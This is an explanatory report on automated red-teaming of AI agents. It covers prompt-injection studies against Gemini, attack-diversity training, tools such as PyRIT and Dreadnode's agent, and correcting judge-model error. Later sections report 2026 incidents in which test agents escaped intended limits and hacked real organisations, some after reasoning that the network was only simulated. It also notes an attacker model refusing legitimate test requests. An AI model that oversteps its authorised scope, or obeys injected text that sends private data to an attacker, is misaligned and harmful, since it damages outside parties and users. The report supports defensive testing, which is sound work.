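In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Tests of new safeguards were still under way when OpenAI published the results, so the loop was not yet complete.

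### What happened when Google attacked Gemini again

Google DeepMind's study is older than the Atlas account but includes retest figures, which the Atlas account lacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemini 2.0, used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, and then attacked the new model.

In the main tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains text planted by an attacker. The conversation already contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a second tool call that sends this detail to the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

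The team used three methods to create these texts:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements, based on how likely Gemini is to make the forbidden tool call.
- Beam search starts with a blunt request, adds random fragments of text, and keeps those that make the forbidden call more likely.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) produces branching sets of rewrites and drops the least promising. It sees only Gemini's output, which makes it the most realistic of the three for an outside attacker.

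A highly successful attack on the unprotected Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create. For training, the team used a fourth method to turn successful attacks into many thousands of variants. It then paired the attacks with safe responses, in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user asked. The team trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and with additional reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar scenarios tested whether the resistance carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

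The table gives the success rate of the best attack that each method found for stealing a passport number.

| Tool and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by about 47 percentage points, but TAP still worked almost every time with the calendar. Gemini 2.5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Shi and colleagues used the same attack methods for training and testing, and they acknowledge that resistance to other methods is unknown.

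Before creating new attacks for Gemini 2.5, the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The replay used several other tools, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But on their own, they would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was. In general, regression tests can show that an old attack has stopped working, but not that the underlying weakness is gone.

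A retest should include both the original attacks and attacks adapted to the new defence. The team also tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 against the three attack methods, which gave 24 combinations. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the originals in 16 of them. In the other eight, the originals did better, possibly because the defence made it harder for the attacker to tell which changes were helping.

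The team also added a defence outside the model, placing a warning not to reveal private information after the retrieved text. This simple addition did more than the retraining. With the calendar, it reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. Against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning, the rate was 10.8%. But Shi and colleagues think the warning probably suits their simple test too well, and a real user may want the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks got past the similar defences they tested.

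### When more attacks made worse training

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks that all use the same few tricks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the defender. The team ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 simulated pairs of tasks, each with one legitimate task and one malicious one. They then trained a separate version of each model on all the successful attacks from each tool.

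They trained the models in two ways. In imitation, the model learned to act as it had on the same task without the attack. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only if it completed the user's task and did not carry out the malicious one.

The team then tested the trained agents on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not part of the training. One was a fixed set of texts that forged the markers separating one message from the next. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that evolves its attacks over generations, could make around 250 attempts on each task.

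The table shows the highest of the three success rates for each agent, and lower is better. It includes a third collection, from PIPETTE, the team's own tool.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Success after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Success after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacks collected on Llama-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
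| Success after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Success after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but the agents trained on PISmith's attacks were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article on the study for Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) notes that the largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three comparisons, the gap was one or two tasks. If two agents were equally robust, a gap of eight tasks out of 40 would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. It also compares trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training made them worse than untrained ones.

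PIPETTE's collection was the largest on both models and produced the most robust agent every time, so a large collection isn't necessarily harmful. He et al. think the important difference is variety. RL-Hammer and PISmith have features to encourage variety, but only in the wording of the attacks. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their tool could pass a check for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

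PIPETTE measures variety by strategy instead. A language model first describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. For example, an attack might pretend that the user's task is finished and then set a new one, or disguise the malicious task as an item on a to-do list. The software then converts each description into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar vectors.

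It then looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. Let X be the table of descriptions, D the basic strategies, and Γ the amount of each strategy in each description. The software chooses D and Γ to minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is large when the combinations reproduce the descriptions poorly. The second is large when reproducing a description takes many strategies at once, and α sets the weight of this second term.

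To score a new attack, the software finds the basic strategies closest to it, and a judge model rates how fully they explain it, from 0 for a completely new strategy to 1 for a familiar one. PIPETTE's attacker earns a bonus of 1 minus this score, so rewording a known strategy earns almost no bonus. The attacker gets the bonus only if the attack works, which avoids rewarding nonsense just because it is new.

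The same score can show how wide a range of attacks a collection covers. The team tested how well each collection explained the attacks with forged markers, which were new to all the tools. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. On Llama-8B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.35, while PIPETTE's reached 0.77.

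Nobody has checked the judge model's scores against human judgement. The collections also differed in size and sampling as well as variety, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety explains the whole gap. The best evidence for their explanation is that PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust agent in all four cases, though the result would be more convincing if another team had run the test.

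Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, but only 15% afterward. A company that measured only attack success rates would also miss this drop and could mistake the damaged agent for a secure one.

PIPETTE's second half is a training method meant to prevent this. The agent learns to check whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Training also rewards individual words that the agent would be more likely to produce if told to ignore the planted text than if told to obey it. An agent that ignores the attack but gives up halfway can then learn which part it got right. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

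On three models, the adaptive attacks beat the complete system in at most 10% of the 40 task pairs. But these attacks used a small attacker model and had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE, so an attacker who studied the defence might do better. PIPETTE also runs the loop only once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only in the retrained agent.

### Counting weaknesses that stay closed

Zorz suggests asking a vendor that has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks how many of them were really the same attack. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, recommends reporting the number of distinct techniques alongside the success rate, because developers reuse successful attacks to train the next model and test the next defence, and any lack of variety affects both.

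Grouping attacks by weakness, meaning the flaw that a single repair would remove, is more useful to a company that wants to repair its agent. Suppose the invoice company's red team runs an automated tool against a test copy and collects 900 successful attacks. The red and blue teams go through the traces together and find four weaknesses. After each repair, the red team writes 100 new attacks on the same weakness, then another 100 three months later, after several software updates.

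| Weakness | Attacks found | Repair | Successes at first retest | Successes three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores suppliers' claims about agreed prices | 640 | Notes no longer accept prices | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| The assistant starts a new task when an email claims the old one is finished | 215 | The company switches to a newer model | 9 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| The file reader passes on hidden text in scans | 40 | The reader removes hidden text | 0 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
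| The records agent obeys messages that claim to come from the clerk | 5 | Software checks who sent each message | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

If the company counted attacks, it could repair only the first weakness and report that it had stopped 71% of the attacks. Three of the four weaknesses would still be open, including the one in the records agent, which might be the most expensive. If it counted weaknesses instead, it would report three closed at the first retest and two after three months, because an update to the file reader undid the third repair. A regression test after every update would have caught this sooner.

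The count depends on how the teams group the attacks, and a team could improve its figures by splitting one easy weakness into five, so the red and blue teams should agree on the groups before repairs begin. A weakness counted as closed may also still be exploitable, since zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. If anyone trains a model on the attacks, the red team should hold some back for the retest. Otherwise, a good result may only show that the model has learned those particular examples.

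By this standard, OpenAI's training greatly weakened the Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks but hasn't been shown to close the weakness behind them, since up to 10% of the attacks may still work. Google's calendar weakness was still open after the retraining, although replaying old attacks had made it look mostly closed.

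## Using AI to speed up testing: PyRIT and Dreadnode's agent

OpenAI trained its own attacker model. Most companies can't afford to do that, but they can automate much of a red team's work with existing tools. These tools differ in how many decisions they leave to the tester, and the table shows three levels of automation.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | At the invoice company |
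|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends a fixed list of attacks and records the results | Write the attacks and define success | Send the same 200 hostile emails after every update |
| Scripted attack | Has one model rewrite the attack after each reply and another judge the result | Choose the goal, the attack method and both models | Run a ten-message conversation that leads up to an invented surcharge |
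| Attack agent | Chooses the methods, writes and runs the scripts, and summarises the results | Set the goals and limits, and check the findings | Ask for any way to get money sent to the wrong account |

Replaying a fixed list of attacks takes few resources and puts every version of an agent through the same test, so it suits regression testing. But a fixed list can't adapt to its target, which is one reason AgentDojo's own attacks did much worse than the ones CAISI's testers wrote. A scripted attack can change its wording after a refusal but keeps to the method the tester chose. An attack agent can also change the method, which makes it harder to keep within the rules of engagement.

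### How PyRIT runs a scripted attack

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is Microsoft's free software for scripted attacks. It can also replay fixed lists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP AI Exchange, describes PyRIT's components. Suppose a tester wants to talk the invoice assistant into accepting a false surcharge.

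1. A dataset supplies the opening messages.
2. A converter can disguise a message, for example by translating it or encoding it as a string of letters and digits.
3. An orchestrator manages the conversation. With a method called Crescendo, an attacker model starts with a harmless question about invoices and asks for slightly more in each message.
4. A target component passes each message to the system under test and collects the reply.
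5. A scorer, often a judge model, rates the reply as yes or no, or on a scale from 1 to 5. The orchestrator then either stops or has the attacker model write another message.
6. A database stores every message, reply and score. PyRIT's developers call it "memory", but it is separate from the agent's own memory.

The Alliance rates PyRIT highly for this kind of work. It can send thousands of messages, apply several scorers at once, and run automatically whenever developers change a model or its instructions.

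### What PyRIT only simulates

PyRIT was built to test models, and by default it records only the text of the target's replies. When PyRIT is used to test an agent, any memory, role or permission is therefore represented only in the text of the messages. The table shows what such a test leaves out.

| Part of the agent | What the PyRIT test does | What the tester still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
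| State | Tells the model that it "remembers" a false instruction, and scores the reply | Whether the agent saved the instruction and will follow it next month |
| Permissions | Tells the model that it is now an administrator, and scores the reply | Whether the software would let the agent do an administrator's work |
| Tool execution | Asks for a forbidden action, and scores the reply | Whether the agent made the tool call |
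| Other agents | Attacks one target at a time | Whether a second agent would obey the first |

A follow-up post by the Alliance gives the example of an agent that replies "I will disable the firewall". PyRIT can score that sentence, but it doesn't check whether the agent disabled the firewall. For the invoice assistant, a missed attack matters more. If the assistant said it wouldn't use a new bank account but paid into it anyway, PyRIT would record a refusal.

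The post recommends recording the agent's tool calls separately and comparing them with its replies. Testers can extend PyRIT to do this because it accepts new targets and scorers. The invoice company could write a target that sends emails to the test mailbox and a scorer that checks the dummy payment records. Writing them would take a programmer some time, but the company could then reuse both for every test.

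The Cloud Security Alliance puts PyRIT's support at 80% for testing how an agent responds to prompts and 40% for testing what actions it takes. These figures appear to be the evaluators' estimates rather than measurements, so the difference between them is more useful than either number.

The evaluation also includes a sample test plan with 20 prompts for memory poisoning and 20 for tool misuse. The plan's goal is for fewer than 5% of attacks to succeed, but 20 prompts are too few to show this. Even if all 20 attacks failed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%. A team would need about 60 failures in a row to support the 5% figure.

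PyRIT saves the most time for people who already know how to attack a model. They still have to choose the method, the attacker model and the judge, and then interpret the results. Many models refuse to write attacks, which limits the choice of attacker model. The Alliance says beginners may find the number of options overwhelming.

### An agent that plans the campaign

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that automates most of this setup. All three authors work for Dreadnode, the security company that built the agent, and Dheekonda also helped create PyRIT.

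The tester describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a message, some of which come from PyRIT. It then writes a Python script, runs it, scores the replies and prepares a report. The tester can then ask it to "try a different attack", for example, without describing the target again.

Dheekonda and colleagues tried the agent on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They gave it 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware or a biased job advertisement. The agent used three attack methods: Crescendo, the TAP method that Google used on Gemini, and a related method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning. It ran them both on their own and combined with four transformations, including translation and role play. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, without anyone writing code. The paper reports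 an attack success rate of 85%.

That figure matches the number of "findings" divided by the number of attacks (573/674), and the agent's platform can record a finding when the judge gives an attack a score as low as 0.3 out of 1. By the paper's classification, 401 attacks fully succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 253 ended in refusals. The full and partial successes total only 421, so if each attack produced at most one finding, the other 152 findings came from attacks that the model refused.

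The rate of full successes was 59.5%. This is still high, but a reader who sees "85% attack success rate" would probably assume the model did what the attacker wanted 85% of the time.

The paper also lists success rates of 96% to 100% for the three methods. An overall rate can't be below the lowest of the rates it combines, so these percentages must count something different, perhaps goals instead of attacks.

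### What the three hours leave out

The paper's title describes a reduction "from weeks to hours". Dheekonda and colleagues measured the three hours, but they estimated the weeks from their experience and didn't time a human team on the same 68 goals. They also acknowledge that a full test, with all the attack methods and types of harm, would take days.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds several limits, partly from an interview with Dheekonda. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading models. The model running the attack agent also sometimes refused to help because it mistook a legitimate test for a harmful request. These refusals are most likely on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons, so an automated test may leave gaps where a developer most needs results.

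Dheekonda also confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing some of the model's harmful outputs word for word. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks. A company shouldn't copy this part of the study, because its red team exists to give the owner a chance to fix problems first.

For the invoice company, the case study's most important limit is that its target was a chat model. The agent's catalogue includes attacks on tools, MCP servers and groups of agents, but the study tested only whether the model would produce harmful text. The results show that an attack agent can run a large jailbreak campaign with little supervision, but not whether it could find the flaw in the supplier register. Two other studies come closer to answering that question.

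### Placing attacks inside NVIDIA's research assistant

AI-Q, NVIDIA's research assistant, searches a company's documents and the web, summarises the results, revises the summary and writes a final report. A planted document may have no effect on that report simply because the search never found it.

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera avoid this problem by putting probes inside the agent. In a sandbox, an injection probe adds the hostile text directly to the search results. Evaluation probes then score the agent's work after the first summary, after the revision and in the final report.

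The team tested 22 scenarios, such as getting AI-Q to add a phishing link to a medical report or false figures to a financial one. Human red teamers first wrote attacks for each scenario, which confirmed that the goal was achievable. Lakera's attacker agent then produced variants. The team used 21 attacks per scenario and ran each one five times, for 2,310 runs in total.

Scores ran from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). For attacks in the search results, the average fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. For attacks the user typed, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. Rewriting the report therefore removed much of the planted material but did not protect against a malicious user.

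The team then added an instruction to the final stage prohibiting unrelated links and text. This roughly halved the average score in the four scenarios the team tested, but at least one attack in each still succeeded completely.

Developers can use the probes to see where an attack loses its effect, which is hard to learn from the final report alone. But the probes don't measure how often an outsider would succeed, because they skip getting a document into the search results. AI-Q also follows a fixed sequence of steps, so an agent that chooses its own tools could react to the same text in ways this study couldn't reveal.

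The invoice company could use the same method to test the bank-account attack. One probe would insert the planted paragraph after the mail filter, and others would check the assistant's message to the records agent, then the supplier register, then the payment request. If the attack stopped at the register, the blue team would know which control had worked. The red team would still have to test the mail filter separately.

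### Giving credit for a partly successful attack

OpenAI's attacker learns from full traces of its failed attempts. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes trajectory-guided red teaming (TrajRed), which gives the attacker a simpler signal, a score for how far each attempt got.

The tester first writes down the sequence of tool calls that would achieve the malicious goal. If this sequence has K calls, and the agent makes the first M of them in the right order, the attack's score is

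R = M / K

Other calls in between don't affect the score. Suppose the theft from the invoice company takes three calls: a message to the records agent, a change to the register and a payment request. An email that gets the register changed but leads to no payment scores 2/3. A test that counted only payments would score it zero, although the email left a false account in the company's records.

TrajRed uses these scores to train an attacker model. It starts from familiar templates, such as one that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. The attacker model writes ten versions of each template for a given task, and the software runs them all against the agent. It then pairs versions of the same template whose scores differ by at least 0.1 and trains the attacker to prefer the better one. Pairs with a larger difference get more weight in training.

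Zhu and Yang tested the method on AgentDojo with a small target model, Qwen3-4B. On the Slack tasks, TrajRed's attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best rival automated attacker. The Slack test contained only 16 pairs of user tasks and malicious goals, so this difference could shrink in a larger test.

They also applied purple teaming in software by building TrajGuard, a defence that uses TrajRed's most successful runs as examples. Before each tool call, and again when a tool returns text, a judge model estimates whether the agent's run is becoming similar to those examples. If the risk is too high, TrajGuard stops the run. It cut TrajRed's success rate to 0.0% without reducing the agent's ordinary work. But the examples came from the same attacker used in the test, so this result is weak evidence that TrajGuard would stop an attacker who trains against it.

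Their experiments also show why a low attack success rate can mislead. A weak agent may resist an attack only because it can't complete the malicious task, just as it fails at many legitimate ones. If the company then switches to a more capable model, the same attack may start to work.

### Does the tester's own software change the result?

An attack agent has its own harness, so an attack may fail because of a problem in the tester's software. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes a test of this by the security vendor Lasso.

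Lasso ran attacks with five attacker models, each in two harnesses: LangChain's deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The instructions, targets and permitted attack tool stayed the same. Each combination of model and harness attempted 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 attacks. The missions were to extract secrets or harmful text from simulated applications in fields such as finance and healthcare.

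The two harnesses did almost equally well on average, but the attacker model Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and only once in the Claude harness. It kept each attack going for an average of 14.3 turns in deepagents but stopped after one turn in the Claude harness. The Claude harness uses Anthropic's message format, and the layer that translated this format for other companies' models seems to have broken the conversation. Anyone who tested only with Kimi K2.6 in the Claude harness would have thought the targets were much safer than they were.

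*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a harness can influence results as much as the model does. Lasso's data support this for Kimi, but mostly because of a compatibility fault that kept a harness from holding a conversation with the model. The near-identical averages suggest that working harnesses may differ much less.

Evidence from outside the security industry is mixed and comes from ordinary tasks rather than attacks. *How good is your harness?* analyses scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark and finds that choosing the best harness helps about as much as choosing the best model. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 coding tasks with each of the two harnesses from Lasso's study. The success rates were 48.8% and 50.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

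Some apparent harness effects are ordinary variation between runs. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study in which switching harnesses changed the outcome on about 13% of the 45 hardest coding tasks. Running the same setup twice also changed the outcome on about 13% of them.

A red team should therefore run its usual setup twice before it attributes a difference to the harness. It should also report the harness and its version along with the model. If an attack agent finds nothing, the team should first check whether the agent's attacks lasted more than one turn.

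### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Automation produces more replies than people can read, so most of these tools rely on judge models. In Lasso's study, the attacking models graded their own attacks and marked 303 as successful. Of those, 155 were false, and the models missed 30 real successes. According to TechTalks, these grades would have put the success rate at about 42%, when the true rate was 25%.

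A team can correct a judged success rate if it knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of successful attacks it recognises, like a detector's recall) and its false-positive rate (here, the share of failed attacks it counts as successes). The observed rate combines both:

observed = sensitivity × true + false-positive rate × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

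Suppose the invoice company's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and it marks 12% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 2.4%. In a test of 1,000 attacks, about 24 would have succeeded. The judge would have correctly marked 22 or 23 of them as successful, along with about 98 attacks that failed, so roughly four out of five reported successes would be wrong.

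The same errors can hide the effect of a repair. If the blue team halved the true rate to 1.2%, the judge's figure would fall only from 12% to 11%, and the team might conclude that the repair had failed.

Lasso's figures imply a more extreme judge, with a sensitivity of about 83% and a false-positive rate of about 29%. Applying the formula to the reported 42% with these error rates gives the true rate of about 25%. This checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, since both error rates come from the same attacks.

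The correction depends on accurate error rates. To estimate the false-positive rate, people have to label a sample of failed attacks by hand. If they label 100 and the judge gets 10 wrong, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The invoice company's true attack success rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 8%. If the formula gives a negative result, either the judge has a lower false-positive rate on this test than on the sample, or there is too little data for a reliable estimate.

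The error rates can also change with the type of attack. If an email gets the assistant to write "payment sent" without sending anything, the judge might be far more likely to misjudge the result than if the assistant had simply refused. The labelled sample should therefore contain the same kinds of attack as the test.

When successes are rare, it may be easier for people to read every reported success. The invoice company would read 120 replies, plus a random sample of the other 880 to look for misses. Better still, a fixed check can often replace the judge. To detect leaked secrets, Michael Sromin of Lasso recommends planting a secret phrase and checking whether that exact phrase appears in the output.

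Judge errors matter more as agents get better at resisting attacks. If attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, as they did on single attempts against Claude Opus 5, even a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would report about six times the true rate. At a success rate near 60%, false successes and missed ones can largely cancel out. This makes judge error somewhat less worrying for the Llama Scout result, but Dheekonda and colleagues used the same Kimi model to write attacks and to judge them, and their case study doesn't give the error rates needed to correct the figure.

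Ghosh and colleagues did check their judge against human labellers on 99 outputs. It gave exactly the same score 76.8% of the time. Its average score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the humans, so its errors had little effect on the average. An engineer deciding whether to repair a particular flaw couldn't rely on the similar averages, because almost a quarter of the individual scores differed.

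### Which work gets faster

AI clearly speeds up writing variants, running attacks and recording results. An attacker that receives useful feedback may not need many variants. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker for whole agents and reports that, in a simulated customer-management system, this attacker typically succeeded after two to five rounds of revision. No single attack strategy dominated, so the attacker needed a range of them.

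Automation may also find more than manual work does. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,674 people attempting 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Pearce and Landers co-wrote both papers. The people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled to begin with, so the difference doesn't show how much a given tester would gain from a tool.

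People still have to decide what a test is for. In the AI-Q study, people designed the scenarios and wrote the first attacks. TrajRed needs someone to specify the malicious goal and the tool calls that lead to it. According to Help Net Security, Dheekonda thinks skilled people also remain better at long chains of reasoning, inventing new combinations of flaws, and deception that depends on context. The surcharge fraud at the invoice company needed all three skills.

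Reviewing the results may become the slowest part of testing. At five minutes each, the 573 findings from Dreadnode's three-hour test would take one person about 48 hours to check. Grouping the findings by weakness would reduce that time. At the invoice company, the clerk should help with the review. An automated report might rate a changed delivery address as harmless, but she would know that the company sends its replacement payment cards there.

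## Keeping a test inside its limits: the incidents of 2026

An attack agent saves its operator time by choosing its own methods, but this means the operator can't predict everything it will do. In 2026, several AI developers admitted that agents in their security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. In most of these tests, a network the developers thought was sealed had a working internet connection.

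The tests measured how well the agents could attack, which developers want to know before they release a model. In a typical test, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The developers switch off the filters that normally block these attacks, so they depend on the test environment to contain the agent.

### One testing company, four developers

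Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, was the first account of the faulty network. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. An outside testing company, Irregular, operated the environment. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

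Irregular also ran the other tests in the table, and all of them had the same fault.

| Developer | Disclosed | Who was affected | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, and a fourth incident in September | Three organisations, one of them a security company, and more outsiders in the fourth incident | Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found |
| OpenAI | 4 August | The owner of one website | OpenAI published a statement after Irregular notified it |
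| Meta | 5 August | One unnamed company | Meta confirmed a press report |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Google confirmed a press report |

The table leaves out OpenAI's Hugging Face case, disclosed on 21 July. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an agent in that case reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, not a configuration error.

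Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed the hacked company's internal systems. Google's tests took place in May, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July. Google notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, but made no announcement until The Wall Street Journal reported the case.

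Google said its safety checks had worked because the model stopped each time before doing further damage. This is a poor reason not to disclose the incidents, because one developer's announcement can lead another to find the same problem. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and found its own incidents within another day.

Adding up the table would probably overstate the number of victims. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, models from several developers attacked the same real website, whose name matched one that Irregular had given a fictional target. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't disclose the total number of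 incidents.

### Why nobody stopped the agents

The open connection would have mattered less if the agents had stayed on the simulated network. In September, Anthropic reported that none of its prompts had specified which systems were in scope. Irregular says the instructions in its scenario included the target's name and internal addresses. Those gave the agent a place to start but didn't forbid it to look elsewhere. In two of the first three incidents, an agent that couldn't reach its simulated target looked for it on the internet.

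The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in its original search and didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million traces and found no other cases as serious as these.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It has since partly revised this view. The models had often written in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated, and Anthropic now thinks this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

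To test this, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus proceeded much less often. A third model, which had stopped by itself in the original test, continued in most of the reruns.

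Newer models do better but still need containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these figures are hard to apply to a real network.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test networks had been sealed, so it makes sense to start with how the companies ran the tests, whatever the models' faults.

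### Anthropic's conditions for starting again

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its internal tests resumed after a brief pause, but the external ones stopped for several weeks, according to Reuters. On 31 August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that they were running again. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

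- Run the test in a sandbox without internet access, where the only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
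- List the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and if it leaves the agreed scope, end the run and alert a person.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no access. An agent that has been told it has no access has reason to conclude that any working connection it finds is simulated. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

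Some tests need the internet, and Irregular argues that without it they can become too unrealistic to show what a criminal could do. For these tests, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. A UK AISI test described by OpenAI (2026) shows why this is difficult. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. It later identified 19 events outside the limits, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

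Anthropic has replayed its own incidents to test its monitors. The new live monitors caught the harmful behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the network as simulated. The result is encouraging for the live monitors, but the replay used known incidents, so it has the same weakness as testing a filter on a fixed list of attacks.

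OpenAI has promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, stop conditions and notification, and Irregular plans to publish a white paper on safe testing. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but that report is about the pace of the company's research and is separate from the work on the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

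### When the target attacks the tester

In the 2026 incidents, the agents harmed outsiders. An attack agent can also endanger the people who run it, because whoever controls the target can manipulate the agent through the target's responses.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined this danger in 12 popular open-source attack agents, using seven language models. The paper describes the tools as having three main parts. The orchestrator is the harness, which also stores the agent's records and enforces any limits. The worker carries out the commands and is usually the only part in contact with the target. The front-end takes the operator's instructions and displays the results.

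The researchers assumed a weak adversary, who controls the target but knows nothing about the operator or the tool. They also switched on the tools' optional protections. Even so, the adversary could take control of the worker in all 12 tools and of the operator's computer in 10. Three of the tools had no sandbox around the worker, so taking control of the worker immediately gave the adversary control of the operator's computer.

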